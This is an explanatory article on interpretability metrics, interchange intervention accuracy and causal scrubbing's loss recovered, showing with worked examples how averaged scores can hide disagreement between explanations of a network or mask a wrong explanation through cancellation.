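# When averaged intervention scores hide disagreement between explanations of a neural network

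## What do interchange intervention accuracy and loss recovered measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to describe, in terms a person can follow, how a trained neural network computes its answers. A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute every activation and trace every multiplication. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical paper whose final version came out in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, starts from the observation that researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, but those facts do not give them an understanding of it.

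An explanation in this field is a simple causal model, plus a claim about where in the network each of the model's variables sits. The model has only a few variables and a rule for computing each one from the others, so we can work out on paper what would happen if one of them had a different value. The explanation is faithful to the extent that making the corresponding change inside the network has the same effect.

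Researchers usually grade an explanation with a single score averaged over many intervention tests, commonly interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) or the percentage of loss recovered. Two explanations can get the same score and still predict different behaviour on particular inputs. How that happens depends on what is averaged, so this section starts with a single test.

### One swap, step by step

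An introductory post from the Stanford AI Lab describes a network that adds three numbers and always gets the sum right. Its correct answers don't show how it does this, because it could add the first two numbers and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Suppose a researcher proposes that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate value S1, stores S1 in the hidden unit L3, keeps the third number separate, and then adds it to S1. An interchange intervention, or swap for short, tests this proposal using two inputs, a base and a source.

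1. Run the network on the source, [4, 5, 6], and record the activation of L3. In the causal model, S1 is 9 on this input.
2. Run the network on the base, [1, 3, 5]. During this run, overwrite L3 with the recorded activation and let everything after it compute as usual.
3. Make the same change in the causal model. S1 would be 4 on the base; set it to 9. The third number is still 5, so the prediction is 14.
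4. Compare the two outputs. If the network also gives 14, the swap counts in favour of the explanation.

The prediction of 14 is useful because it differs from the correct sums of both inputs, 9 and 15. If L3 had no influence on the output, the network would still give 9, and if L3 carried only the first number, it would give 4 + 3 + 5 = 12. But a single swap is weak evidence. The output would also be 12 if L3 carried the sum of the last two numbers, so this swap cannot distinguish that case from L3 carrying only the first number. A source such as [2, 2, 6] would be worse because its first two numbers add up to 4, as the base's do. The explanation would then predict an unchanged output of 9, and a unit with no influence on the output would pass the test.

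### Saying where the variables are

The claim that L3 carries S1 is part of an alignment, which Geiger and colleagues formally define in *Causal Abstraction*. An alignment assigns each variable of the causal model its own group of low-level variables in the network, with a leftover group for everything the explanation ignores. For each causal variable, it also supplies a function from the activations of that variable's group to the variable's values.

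For intermediate variables, the researcher can derive this function by running the network and the causal model on the same inputs. On the input [4, 5, 6], S1 is 9 in the causal model, so L3's activation on that input stands for 9. If two inputs give L3 the same activation but the causal model gives S1 different values, the explanation does not hold under that alignment. Activations that no input produces have no interpretation, which is one reason for copying values from real runs.

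Often no single neuron or tidy group of neurons matches a variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each coded as 0 or 1. Its two hidden units are

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and it answers "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. It is right on all four inputs. Now take the explanation that h1 carries the first input and h2 the second. With base [0, 1] and source [1, 1], copying h1 should turn the answer into "true". The copied value is 0.60, h2 stays at 0.94, and the total is −0.26, so the network answers "false" and the explanation fails the test. Yet the hidden units are only the two inputs seen through axes tilted by 20 degrees. If one rotates the axes back, copies the first rotated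 coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the total becomes 0.08 and the answer is "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which the same paper introduces, finds such a rotation automatically. Given a causal model and a layer of the network, it adjusts a rotation matrix by gradient descent so that swaps in the rotated coordinates give the outputs the causal model predicts. Geiger and colleagues found a rotation with an IIA of 100% in a network trained to tell whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Because the search depends on the causal model, each explanation gets its own rotation. A comparison of two explanations with DAS therefore uses the best alignment gradient descent could find for each, which may not be the best possible.

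### From single swaps to an accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network gives the predicted output. For n pairs of base b and source s,

IIA = (1/n) × Σ 1[ N(b, s) = H(b, s) ],

where N(b, s) is the network's output after the swap, H(b, s) is the causal model's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket counts 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. If base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy. That makes IIA the stricter test of the two. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and an imperfect IIA, as the AND network does under the first alignment.

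The average is taken over pairs of inputs, and the number of possible pairs is the square of the number of inputs. Geiger and colleagues work through the task about pairs of objects with only three shapes. This gives 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 base–source pairs for swaps of one variable and 531,441 combinations when two variables take their values from two separate sources. A computer can run all of these on a small network, and Geiger and colleagues did so for one they had built by hand. Tasks for language models can have far more pairs. The arithmetic task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which was set up to compare interpretability methods, has about 75,000 questions and therefore more than five billion possible pairs. Researchers sample from these or fix one set of pairs in advance, and the accuracy they report is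 for those pairs only.

Interchange intervention accuracy depends heavily on how the pairs of base and source inputs are chosen. For example, Mueller and colleagues test one explanation in which a language model adds two-digit numbers using a variable that records whether to carry a one. When base and source are random sums, swapping this variable should change the answer about half the time. Swapping a part of the network that had nothing to do with the calculation would never change the answer, so that part would score about 50% on random pairs but 0% on pairs chosen so that the carry always differs. Mueller and colleagues therefore mix the two kinds of pair. They also remove every example in which the model answers the base or source question wrongly, so the score doesn't measure how well the explanation accounts for the model's mistakes.

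### The mean is one choice among several

In the general theory, IIA is a special case. An exact abstraction is all-or-nothing, since every permitted intervention must have matching effects in the network and in the causal model. Geiger and colleagues relax this into an approximate abstraction, which depends on three choices:

- a similarity measure, which compares the state of the network after an intervention (translated into the variables of the causal model) with the state of the causal model after the matching intervention;
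- a probability distribution over interventions, which fixes how much weight each one gets;
- a statistic, which turns the resulting spread of similarity values into one number.

IIA scores similarity as 1 when the outputs match and 0 otherwise, and uses the expected value, or mean, as its statistic. The definition allows other statistics. In 2019, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern proposed using the maximum distance, a worst-case statistic that does not involve probabilities.

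An example from *Causal Abstraction* shows the difference, although the paper uses it only to illustrate the definition. One model adds two whole numbers, and the comparison uses only the last digit of the result. A second model adds the two last digits and keeps the whole sum. For 12 + 13 both give 5, but for 17 + 25 the first gives 2 and the second gives 12. Of the hundred possible pairs of last digits, 55 add up to less than 10 and have an error of 0, while the other 45 have an error of exactly 10. The mean error is 4.5, as Geiger and colleagues report, the median is 0 and the maximum is 10. Someone who saw only the mean could not tell that the second model is perfect on one easily described set of inputs and wrong by 10 on all the others.

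For IIA, the maximum error would be too coarse a measure. Each swap either matches or fails, so the maximum would be the same for one failure in a million swaps as for a million failures, and the graded notion would reduce to the exact one. The mean at least reflects how common the failures are.

### Causal scrubbing and the loss it leaves

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes a second way of scoring explanations. The swaps described so far usually change a variable's value and check whether the output changes as predicted. Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should not matter according to the explanation, and checks whether the network maintains its performance.

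There are two kinds of permitted replacement. If a part of the network carries a variable, its activation may be replaced with its activation on any other input where the variable has the same value. If a part is irrelevant, its activation may come from any input. The second kind is a resample ablation, which replaces a component's activation with its activation on another, randomly drawn input. Redwood Research prefers this to setting the activation to zero or to its average, because the network does produce the resampled activation on some input, and only the connection with the current input is lost.

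Suppose we explain the adding network by claiming that L3 carries the sum of the first two numbers, the unit L1 carries the third number, and the unit L2 does nothing. On the input [1, 3, 5], L3 may then take its activation from [2, 2, 6], whose first two numbers also add up to 4. L1 may take its activation from [7, 0, 5], and L2 from any input. All these replacements happen in the same run, and the output should still be 9. The full procedure draws a random input from the dataset and works backwards from the output to the inputs, making as many permitted replacements as it can at every stage. It repeats this for many random inputs and averages the results.

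The procedure checks whether inputs that share a value of the variable are interchangeable at that point in the network. Interchangeability is a weaker claim than that the activation represents the variable, and Redwood Research accepts that the test cannot rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

The result is usually a loss, a penalty that is small when the network gives high probability to the right answer and large when it does not. To make losses comparable, the appendix to *Causal scrubbing* places them on a scale between two reference points. One is the average loss of the intact model. The other is the randomised loss, the average loss after the correct labels have been shuffled among the inputs so that the model's outputs no longer have anything to do with them. Then

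loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − randomised loss) / (model loss − randomised loss),

expressed as a percentage. Take an invented classifier that answers yes-or-no questions, half of each kind, and always gives 99% probability to the right answer. Its loss (the negative natural logarithm of that probability) is 0.01. After shuffling, half of its confident answers are wrong, each at a cost of 4.61, and the average rises to 2.31. If the average loss after scrubbing is 0.47, the explanation recovers (0.47 − 2.31) / (0.01 − 2.31), or 80%.

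The 80% should be compared with the 70% that a model would score on the same scale by ignoring its input and answering "50%" every time, which gives a loss of 0.69. The randomised baseline is so poor because a confident model with shuffled labels has a higher loss than one that always answers "50%". According to the appendix, the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and can fall below zero or exceed 100%. It exceeds 100% whenever the scrubbed model does better on average than the intact one.

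A loss of 0.47 can also arise in more than one way. The scrubbed model might be confidently wrong on one question in ten and as good as before on the rest, or it might assign a probability of about 62.5% to the right answer on every question. Both patterns recover 80% of the loss, but they would suggest quite different views of where the explanation fails. Because the comparison is between two averages, improvements on some inputs can also offset worse results on others, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*.

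Redwood Research chose the average deliberately. In the appendix, it considers comparing the full distribution of behaviour before and after scrubbing, but argues against this because an explanation would then have to account for noise as well. Even a randomly initialised network, which does nothing of interest, would need its particular outputs explained.

### What gets reported

In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, researchers from many of the field's groups try to agree on standard measures, so it gives a fair idea of current practice. It covers four tasks and five models and has two tracks.

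The first track concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that is supposed to be enough to produce a given behaviour. To test one, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. Mueller and colleagues measure the remainder with a ratio of the same form as loss recovered,

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(network) − m(empty)),

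where m is the gap between the network's raw scores for two competing answers and "empty" is the network with every component replaced. They compute this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them, and combine the results into one area under a curve. Another common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), which is zero when the intact network's output probabilities P and the altered network's probabilities Q are the same and grows as they come apart. Some methods for finding circuits use it as a training target.

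Explanations of the kind discussed above belong to the second track, which uses IIA for every task except one. That task uses mean squared error, which is also an average. These scores already average over swaps, and each main entry in the headline tables averages them again over several sets of base–source pairs and over the model's layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

Averaging over layers can reverse the ranking of two methods. In the explanation of how Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, answers multiple-choice questions, one variable is the answer itself. DAS locates it with a mean IIA of 95% across layers and 97% in the best layer. The crudest method on the list, which copies a layer's whole activation vector at the chosen word, has a mean of only 61% but reaches 100% in its best layer. Mueller and colleagues attribute the low mean to the method's inability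 to separate the answer from the explanation's other variable, the answer's position in the list of choices. A high mean therefore requires separating the two variables at many depths, while a high best-layer score requires success in only one layer.

Each layer's score is itself an average over individual swaps, and the tables do not break it down. For the carry variable in Llama-3.1 8B, a somewhat larger model from Meta, the best entry is a mean of 54% across layers, with 65% in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success in these results, and suggest that the model may have no such variable or may store it in a form that rotations cannot pick out. An IIA of 65% could come from an explanation that is right for some recognisable class of sums and wrong for the rest, or from one whose failures are scattered across all sums.

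## How can two explanations have the same accuracy and disagree about particular inputs?

IIA measures how often an explanation's predictions are correct, but not which swaps it gets wrong. Two explanations can each fail on one swap in eight but fail on different sets of swaps. They predict different outputs on any swap where only one of them fails. A network with three input bits is small enough to show this by listing every swap. The example is hypothetical, and its numbers come from counting every case by hand.

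### Three bits and 64 swaps

The network takes three bits, a, b and c, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and outputs a OR b OR c. The output is 1 unless all three bits are 0. A researcher inspects one site inside the network. The site in fact holds b, while a and c reach the output by other routes. The researcher does not know this and considers two explanations:

- Explanation A: the site holds (a OR b), which the network then combines with c.
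- Explanation B: the site holds (b OR c), which the network then combines with a.

Both causal models give the right answer on all eight inputs, because combining the bits in a different order does not change the result. Ordinary testing therefore cannot distinguish them.

Swaps can. Let the base be (a, b, c) and the source (a′, b′, c′). Copying the site from the source replaces b with b′ and leaves a and c as they were. After the swap,

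- the network outputs a OR b′ OR c;
- explanation A predicts a′ OR b′ OR c;
- explanation B predicts a OR b′ OR c′.

Under explanation A, the intervention should transfer a′ along with b′, but it transfers b′ without a′. If b′ or c is 1, the network and explanation A both give 1 whatever a and a′ are, so A fails exactly when b′ = 0, c = 0 and a differs from a′. Each of these three conditions holds for half of the 64 base–source pairs, independently of the other two, so A fails on 8 pairs and has an IIA of 56/64, or 87.5%. B fails when b′ = 0, a = 0 and c differs from c′, which is also 8 pairs, so its IIA is 87.5% too.

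Only two pairs are on both lists of failures. The table gives one pair of each kind, with the bits in the order a, b, c.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Base | Source | Network after swap | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A wrong | 6 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only B wrong | 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
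| Both wrong | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The explanations predict different outputs on 12 pairs, almost a fifth of the total, and nothing in the two scores gives this away.

Scoring each base separately shows part of the disagreement. Each base has eight possible sources. Because b has no effect on the result, the eight bases form four pairs, and the two bases in each pair differ only in b.

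| Base | Score of A | Score of B | Sources on which A and B differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, c = 0 | 75% | 75% | 2 of 8 |
| a = 1, c = 0 | 75% | 100% | 2 of 8 |
| a = 0, c = 1 | 100% | 75% | 2 of 8 |
| a = 1, c = 1 | 100% | 100% | none |

A scores 75% when the base has c = 0 and 100% otherwise, and B does the same with a. The table therefore shows that the explanations fail on different bases. But they tie in the first row, even though they differ there on as many sources as in the second and third rows. If the results were grouped by source instead of base, both explanations would score 75% when b′ = 0 and 100% when b′ = 1, so the two columns would be identical.

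The score of 87.5% also looks better than it is. If the site had no influence on the output, swaps would never change the answer, and explanation A would still be right on 52 of the 64 pairs (81%), because an OR of three bits is nearly always 1. For the site actually tested, the correct explanation, that it holds b, is right on all 64 pairs.

Neither A nor B is an exact abstraction as Geiger and colleagues define it in *Causal Abstraction*, because under each one the same value at the site would have to mean two different things. The inputs (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both produce a 0 at the site, but under A that 0 would have to mean 0 for the first input and 1 for the second. B has the same problem with the inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

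### How far apart can two explanations be, given their scores?

The scores constrain how much the two explanations disagree if both are tested on the same swaps. Let p and q be the explanations' accuracies, and let D be the share of swaps on which they predict different outputs.

If both explanations are right about a swap, both have predicted what the network did, so they agree. They can therefore differ only where at least one of them fails. One fails on a share 1 − p of the swaps and the other on 1 − q, so D can be no larger than the sum of the two, 2 − p − q, and of course no larger than 1. In the other direction, they must differ wherever one is right and the other wrong. The explanation with the higher score has to be right on at least |p − q| of the swaps where the other fails. Together,

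|p − q| ≤ D ≤ min(1, 2 − p − q).

Two explanations that each score 90% may agree on every swap or differ on up to 20% of them. This maximum falls as the scores rise, from all of the swaps at 50% each to none at 100% each. Two explanations that each scored 99% over all of the more than five billion possible pairs in the benchmark arithmetic task could still differ on more than 100 million. These limits apply only to the swaps used to compute the scores, not to pairs that nobody ran.

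When there are only two possible outputs, two explanations that both fail on a swap must make the same prediction, so D is exactly the sum of the two failure rates minus twice the share of swaps on which both fail. For the three bits, this gives 8 + 8 − 2 × 2 = 12 pairs, compared with an upper bound of 16. With more possible outputs, two explanations can both be wrong and still disagree, for instance by predicting sums of 12 and 10 when the network outputs 9.

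Researchers who compare people with image classifiers have a similar problem. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) argues that two systems with the same accuracy may use very different strategies, and that researchers should check whether they make errors on the same images. Some overlap is expected by chance. Two independent systems with accuracies p and q would both be right or both be wrong on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the images. Error consistency, written κ, is the observed share minus this expected share, divided by 1 minus the expected share. It is 0 when the overlap matches chance and 1 when the errors coincide completely. The paper found that standard image-recognition networks were highly consistent with one another, more so than people were with other people. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on line drawings and on images that combined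 the shape of one object with the texture of another.

We can apply the same formula to explanations A and B, which are right together or wrong together on 52 of 64 pairs, or 81.3%. Two unrelated guessers with the same accuracy would be expected to match on 78.1% of pairs, so κ is 0.14 and the errors of A and B are only weakly related.

The lower limit, |p − q|, also restricts this measure. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that κ can never be high for two classifiers with very different accuracies, so a low value may reflect only the difference in accuracy. With accuracies of 95% and 60%, for example, the two must differ on at least 35% of the images, and κ cannot exceed about 0.15 even if the weaker classifier gets every image wrong that the better one does. If both classifiers are perfect, κ is undefined because there are no errors to compare.

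### When each explanation has its own alignment

Geirhos and colleagues require both systems to respond to exactly the same images. The corresponding condition for explanations is that both make predictions about the same swap, with the same base, source and part of the network. A and B meet this condition because they are claims about the same site. Under DAS, explanations usually don't meet it, because each gets its own rotation.

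The first step of the derivation above was that two correct predictions must agree because both match a single output of the network. This step fails if the two explanations' swaps copy different sets of directions in a layer, because the network then runs once for each swap and may give two different outputs. The explanations can then both be right while predicting different things for the same base and source.

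*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) gives an example. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. They then used DAS to search each layer for each input number, each sum of two of them, and the total, learning a separate subspace for each candidate. In the first four layers, the explanations that a subspace holds X and that a subspace holds Z both have high IIA. With 1 + 3 + 5 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source, the X explanation predicts 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 and the Z explanation predicts 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. Across all possible pairs, the two predictions differ about 93% of the time. If both explanations scored 100%, the limits would allow no disagreement.

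This is possible because the network keeps both numbers and each swap changes only one of them. The partial sums X + Y and Y + Z, which do look like rival explanations, can also have equal scores and disagree about particular inputs. If their scores in some layer were equal, we still wouldn't know how often their predictions match, or even whether they are alternative descriptions of the same part of the network.

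Two explanations can also have the same accuracy and make the same predictions. In the task about two pairs of objects, Geiger and colleagues compared an explanation with two variables (whether the left pair is equal, and whether the right pair is) with one that has only the variable for the left pair. In the first layer of one network, both reached an IIA of 0.99, each with its own rotation. When the left variable is swapped, the two causal models always predict the same output. The scores alone do not distinguish this case from that of X and Z.

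Searching separately for each explanation's alignment might also produce some of the score. Geiger and colleagues tested this by running DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, because there was so much random structure to choose from. Two explanations could therefore tie partly because the search for one of them had more possible alignments to try and found one that raised its score.

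The same limits apply when both explanations predict the results of swaps made under a single fixed alignment. An alignment trained for one explanation will tend to favour it, so it would be fairer to run the comparison twice, once with the alignment trained for each explanation.

### One average, even or concentrated failure

The 65% for the carry variable left open whether the failures were scattered or confined to one class of sums. A much higher score can leave the same doubt. Take 100 inputs and run all 10,000 ordered pairs. An IIA of 90% means 1,000 failures, which could lie in any of these patterns:

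- Every base fails with 10 of its 100 sources. The score is 90% for each base.
- Ten bases fail with every source, and the other 90 never fail. The score is 0% for ten bases and 100% for the rest.
- The inputs form a group of 95 and a group of 5, and swaps succeed within a group but fail between groups. This makes 950 failures, so the average is 90.5%. Bases in the large group score 95%, and bases in the small group score 5%.

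The average applies to every input in the first pattern and to none in the second. In the third, a low score for one base need not mean that the explanation misdescribes that input. The explanation is correct for each of the five bases when the source is also one of the five, and these bases score low only because most of the available sources are outside that group.

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an explanation that passes 70% of its swaps is mostly successful or could be completely misleading. The answer depends on which swaps fail. Evenly spread failures suggest that the site carries the variable imperfectly, or along with something else. Failures that fill one recognisable class of inputs suggest that the explanation lacks a condition, which one might be able to add. The failures of explanation A are of this second type and are not random. It fails on every pair with b′ = 0, c = 0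 and a different from a′, and on no other pair, which gives an error rate of 12.5%.

Something very close to the three-bit case occurred in a trained network. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, where each of the three conditions is true half of the time. They tested the explanation that a certain site holds the final answer and got an IIA of about 0.78, but the site tracked only o3. By the same counting as before, a site that held exactly o3 would score 13/16, or about 0.81, as "the final answer", so the observed score is close to what one would expect from a site with no information about o1 and o2. When Li and colleagues looked for a set of inputs within which almost every swap succeeds, they found mostly inputs for which (o1 AND o2) is false. On those inputs the answer is simply o3, so swaps among them cannot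 distinguish the wrong explanation from the right one.

Inputs also fall into groups with different scores in larger models. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) reports tests of the explanation that Alpaca, a language model, compares a number separately with a lower and an upper boundary. The best IIA in the main experiment was 0.86. IIA rose on inputs that Alpaca answered correctly and dropped significantly on a set of 1,000 inputs that it answered wrongly. On the wrongly answered set, IIA was still far above the model's accuracy, which was zero by construction, and the parts of the network with high scores were largely the same. The explanation therefore seems to describe something real in both groups, but the overall IIA depends on the proportion of wrongly answered inputs in the test. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark leaves those inputs out. Doing so removes one source of variation,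 but an average can still combine other groups with different scores, since nobody knows in advance which property of the inputs to sort by.

### Testing where the rivals differ

When two explanations are proposed for the same site, most swaps don't help us choose between them. A and B predict the same result for 52 of the 64 swaps. We can identify the other 12 before running the network, because they depend only on the two causal models. Exactly one explanation is right on each of those 12, and A and B are each right on 6, so their overall accuracy is the same.

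Two total scores can differ only because of swaps on which exactly one explanation is right, so explanations with equal totals must also tie on the swaps where they disagree. The targeted test cannot break such a tie, but it sets a different standard of comparison, because a correct explanation would be right on every one of these swaps. If the site had really held (a OR b), the result would have been 12 to 0, and B's overall score would have been 81%. A result of 6 to 6 is therefore a sign that both explanations are wrong, which is much harder to see from two scores of 87.5%.

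If the scores are close but not equal, the same test shows how to interpret the gap. Suppose two explanations of a yes-or-no output score 90% and 88% on the same swaps. If their predictions differ on 2% of the swaps, the higher-scoring explanation is right on all of those, and the other gets nothing right that it misses. If they differ on 22%, the higher-scoring explanation is right on 12% of the swaps where the other is wrong, and the reverse is true on 10%, so each accounts for many cases that the other gets wrong.

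Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed their experiment in *Mixing Mechanisms* to include this kind of test. They studied how language models answer questions about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". Earlier work had favoured a positional explanation, in which the model works out which item the question concerns, say the second, and retrieves the answer from that position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues added two alternatives, a lexical explanation in which the model looks up the item containing the name in the question, and a reflexive explanation in which it holds a direct pointer to the answer word.

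In this example, the base is the list above, with a question about Tim. In the source, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copy the model's internal state at the last word of the source into the run on the base. The positional explanation predicts "jam", which is second in the base list. The lexical explanation predicts "ale", because that is what Ann loves in the base, and the reflexive explanation predicts "pie", the answer to the source question. If the copied state had no effect, the answer would remain "tea".

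With lists of 20 items, none of the three explanations was best at every position. In Gemma-2 2B, the positional explanation accounted for the model's answers when the source question pointed to the beginning or end of the list, but for only about 20% of them in the middle, where the lexical and reflexive explanations did better. This would also explain why the positional explanation did so well in earlier experiments with two or three items, since such short lists have few or no middle positions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues eventually combined all three mechanisms in one model.

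A design like this can distinguish only between the explanations it was built to compare. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that "pie" is both the word the reflexive pointer refers to and the answer to the source question. The swap would therefore give the same result if the copied state contained only the answer and no pointer, and they had to run a separate experiment to rule this out.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for narrowing down candidate explanations that fit the same observations. It picks an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs it, discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result, and repeats until no permitted intervention separates the survivors. If the true explanation was among the candidates, all survivors are guaranteed to agree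 with it on every permitted intervention, including those that were never run. The paper tests the procedure on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which ink colour was correlated with the size of the number, so unedited images could not show whether a network relied on shape or colour. Using edits that recoloured or exchanged digits, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image. Random probing with the same stopping rule required about eight times as much change to the original image.

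The guarantee does not hold if the true explanation is missing from the list, and the procedure cannot detect this. Khanzadeh and colleagues built three networks in which the output bypassed a unit that every candidate explanation included. The candidates all gave this unit the same role, so testing where they differed could not reveal that it had no effect. The procedure ended with a false guarantee in 97% of the runs that allowed interventions on the unit and had the larger of two resource limits. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of these false guarantees.

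The same problem would arise in the three-bit network if A and B were the only candidates. The first swap on which they differ eliminates one of them. The procedure then stops because there is no other explanation to compare with the remaining one, which is wrong on 8 of the 64 pairs. Testing it on twenty random swaps would reveal the error with a probability of about 93%. Running all 12 contested swaps instead of stopping after the first would always reveal it, because whichever explanation survives the first swap is wrong on six of the others.

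## How can a wrong explanation recover all of the loss, and is that a fault?

An IIA of 100% rules out hidden failures among the tested swaps, because no success elsewhere can make up for a failed swap. Loss recovered offers no such guarantee, because scrubbing can lower the loss on an input as well as raise it. If ℓ is the network's loss on an input and s its loss on the same input after scrubbing, rearranging the formula for loss recovered gives

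loss recovered = 1 − (average of s − ℓ) / (randomised loss − model loss).

The score is 100% whenever the changes s − ℓ add up to zero. This can happen because every change is zero, or because improvements on some inputs offset equally large deteriorations on others, which is called cancellation.

### Two constructed cases

Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and three co-authors built two examples of cancellation for their 2023 post *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. They used small hand-written computations instead of trained networks, so they knew the right explanation in advance. They make no claim about how often such cases arise in practice. In both examples, the loss is the absolute error, the distance between the output and the correct answer.

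In the first case, the input is two bits, and the correct answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The model returns the first bit, but the wrong explanation is that it returns the second. Scrubbing can therefore replace an input with any input that has the same second bit, so the first bit, which the model uses, becomes 0 or 1 at random.

| Input | Correct answer | Model's output | Loss before | Average loss after scrubbing | Change |
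|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The average loss is 0.5 before and after scrubbing. Scheurer and colleagues measured 0.51 after scrubbing, attributed the difference to sampling, and counted the result as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined, because shuffling the labels also gives a loss of 0.5 and the formula divides zero by zero. The model does no better than chance at XOR, so there is no performance for an explanation to recover. The loss stays at 0.5 under the correct explanation, the wrong one, and the claim that neither bit matters.

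The other case does not have this problem. The input is a list of numbers. The last is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the others are digits from 0 to 9. The correct answer is the sum. The model adds up the whole list and then adds 2, so it is always wrong by 2, but shuffling the labels would raise its loss to 6. The wrong explanation claims that the last number is irrelevant. Scrubbing may then take the last number from another input, with three possible results:

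- In half of the runs the new number is the same as the old one, and the loss stays at 2.
- In a quarter of the runs −1 replaces +1. The output falls by 2, which happens to correct the model's error, and the loss is 0.
- In a quarter of the runs +1 replaces −1. The output rises by 2 and the loss is 4.

The average is again 2, so the explanation recovers (2 − 6) / (2 − 6), or 100%, of the loss, even though the model uses the last number on every input.

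Averaging the absolute value of each change in loss exposes the failure, because improvements and deteriorations then both count against the explanation. In the list example the changes are 0, −2 and +2, and the mean absolute change is 1.0. In the XOR example it is 0.5. For a correct explanation it would be zero in both. A commenter on the post suggested this measure. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual samples, and say the developers of causal scrubbing told them they were starting to do the same.

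The signed changes also help identify the variable the explanation left out. The average loss drops from 2 to 1 for inputs ending in +1 and rises from 2 to 3 for inputs ending in −1, so someone who sorted the inputs by their last number would see that it was missing from the explanation.

The result depends on whether one takes the absolute value of the change in loss before or after averaging runs, because scrubbing is random and a researcher may scrub each input many times. Suppose the last number could also be 0. An input ending in 0 would have a loss of 1, 2 or 3 after scrubbing, depending on the replacement, and these average to 2, its original loss. If one averaged the runs for each input first, all inputs ending in 0 would look perfectly explained, and the mean absolute change over the whole dataset would be 0.67. Taking the absolute value for each run before averaging gives 0.89.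 The commenter expected some cancellation of opposite effects within single inputs to remain, but thought this problem less likely in practice.

### Where do the improvements come from?

Cancellation requires scrubbing to help on some inputs. In the list example, scrambling part of the network helps because the model has a fixed error that a random replacement sometimes corrects. Redwood Research gives a more extreme case, in which scrubbing according to a false explanation brings the right answers into the run.

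The model's task is to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. Half of the inputs are in easy mode and half in hard mode. A correct guess earns 2 points in easy mode and 10 in hard mode, while a wrong guess loses 1 point in easy mode and 20 in hard mode. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The model guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points. Suppose someone claims instead that the model gives its guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode.

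Scrubbing may replace an input with any other input for which the explanation gives the same answer. For a hard input whose correct answer is 1, half of the replacements are easy inputs on which the model guesses 1, so the output is correct and scores 10 points. The other half are hard inputs, which score nothing, so the average on hard inputs rises from 0 to 5. On easy inputs, the average falls from 0.5 to 0.25 because half of the replacements are hard inputs. The overall average is about 2.6 points, more than ten times the model's average without scrubbing.

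Trained networks can gain from scrubbing in less contrived ways. Some contain a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, and other parts that inhibit it. On inputs where the rule is right, the inhibiting parts only do harm. Redwood Research points to the circuit GPT-2 small uses to identify who received something in a sentence, where some components push against the name that others promote. An explanation that leaves out the inhibiting parts will make the network score better on such inputs, and this gain can hide the absence of another component that contributes.

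### How much can the average hide?

Loss cannot fall below zero, so scrubbing cannot lower the loss on an input by more than the model's original loss on it. The mean absolute change is therefore at most the model's average loss plus the average scrubbed loss. If an explanation recovers exactly 100% of the loss, these averages are equal, and the limit is twice the model's average loss. In the list example, the limit is 4 and the actual mean absolute change is 1.0.

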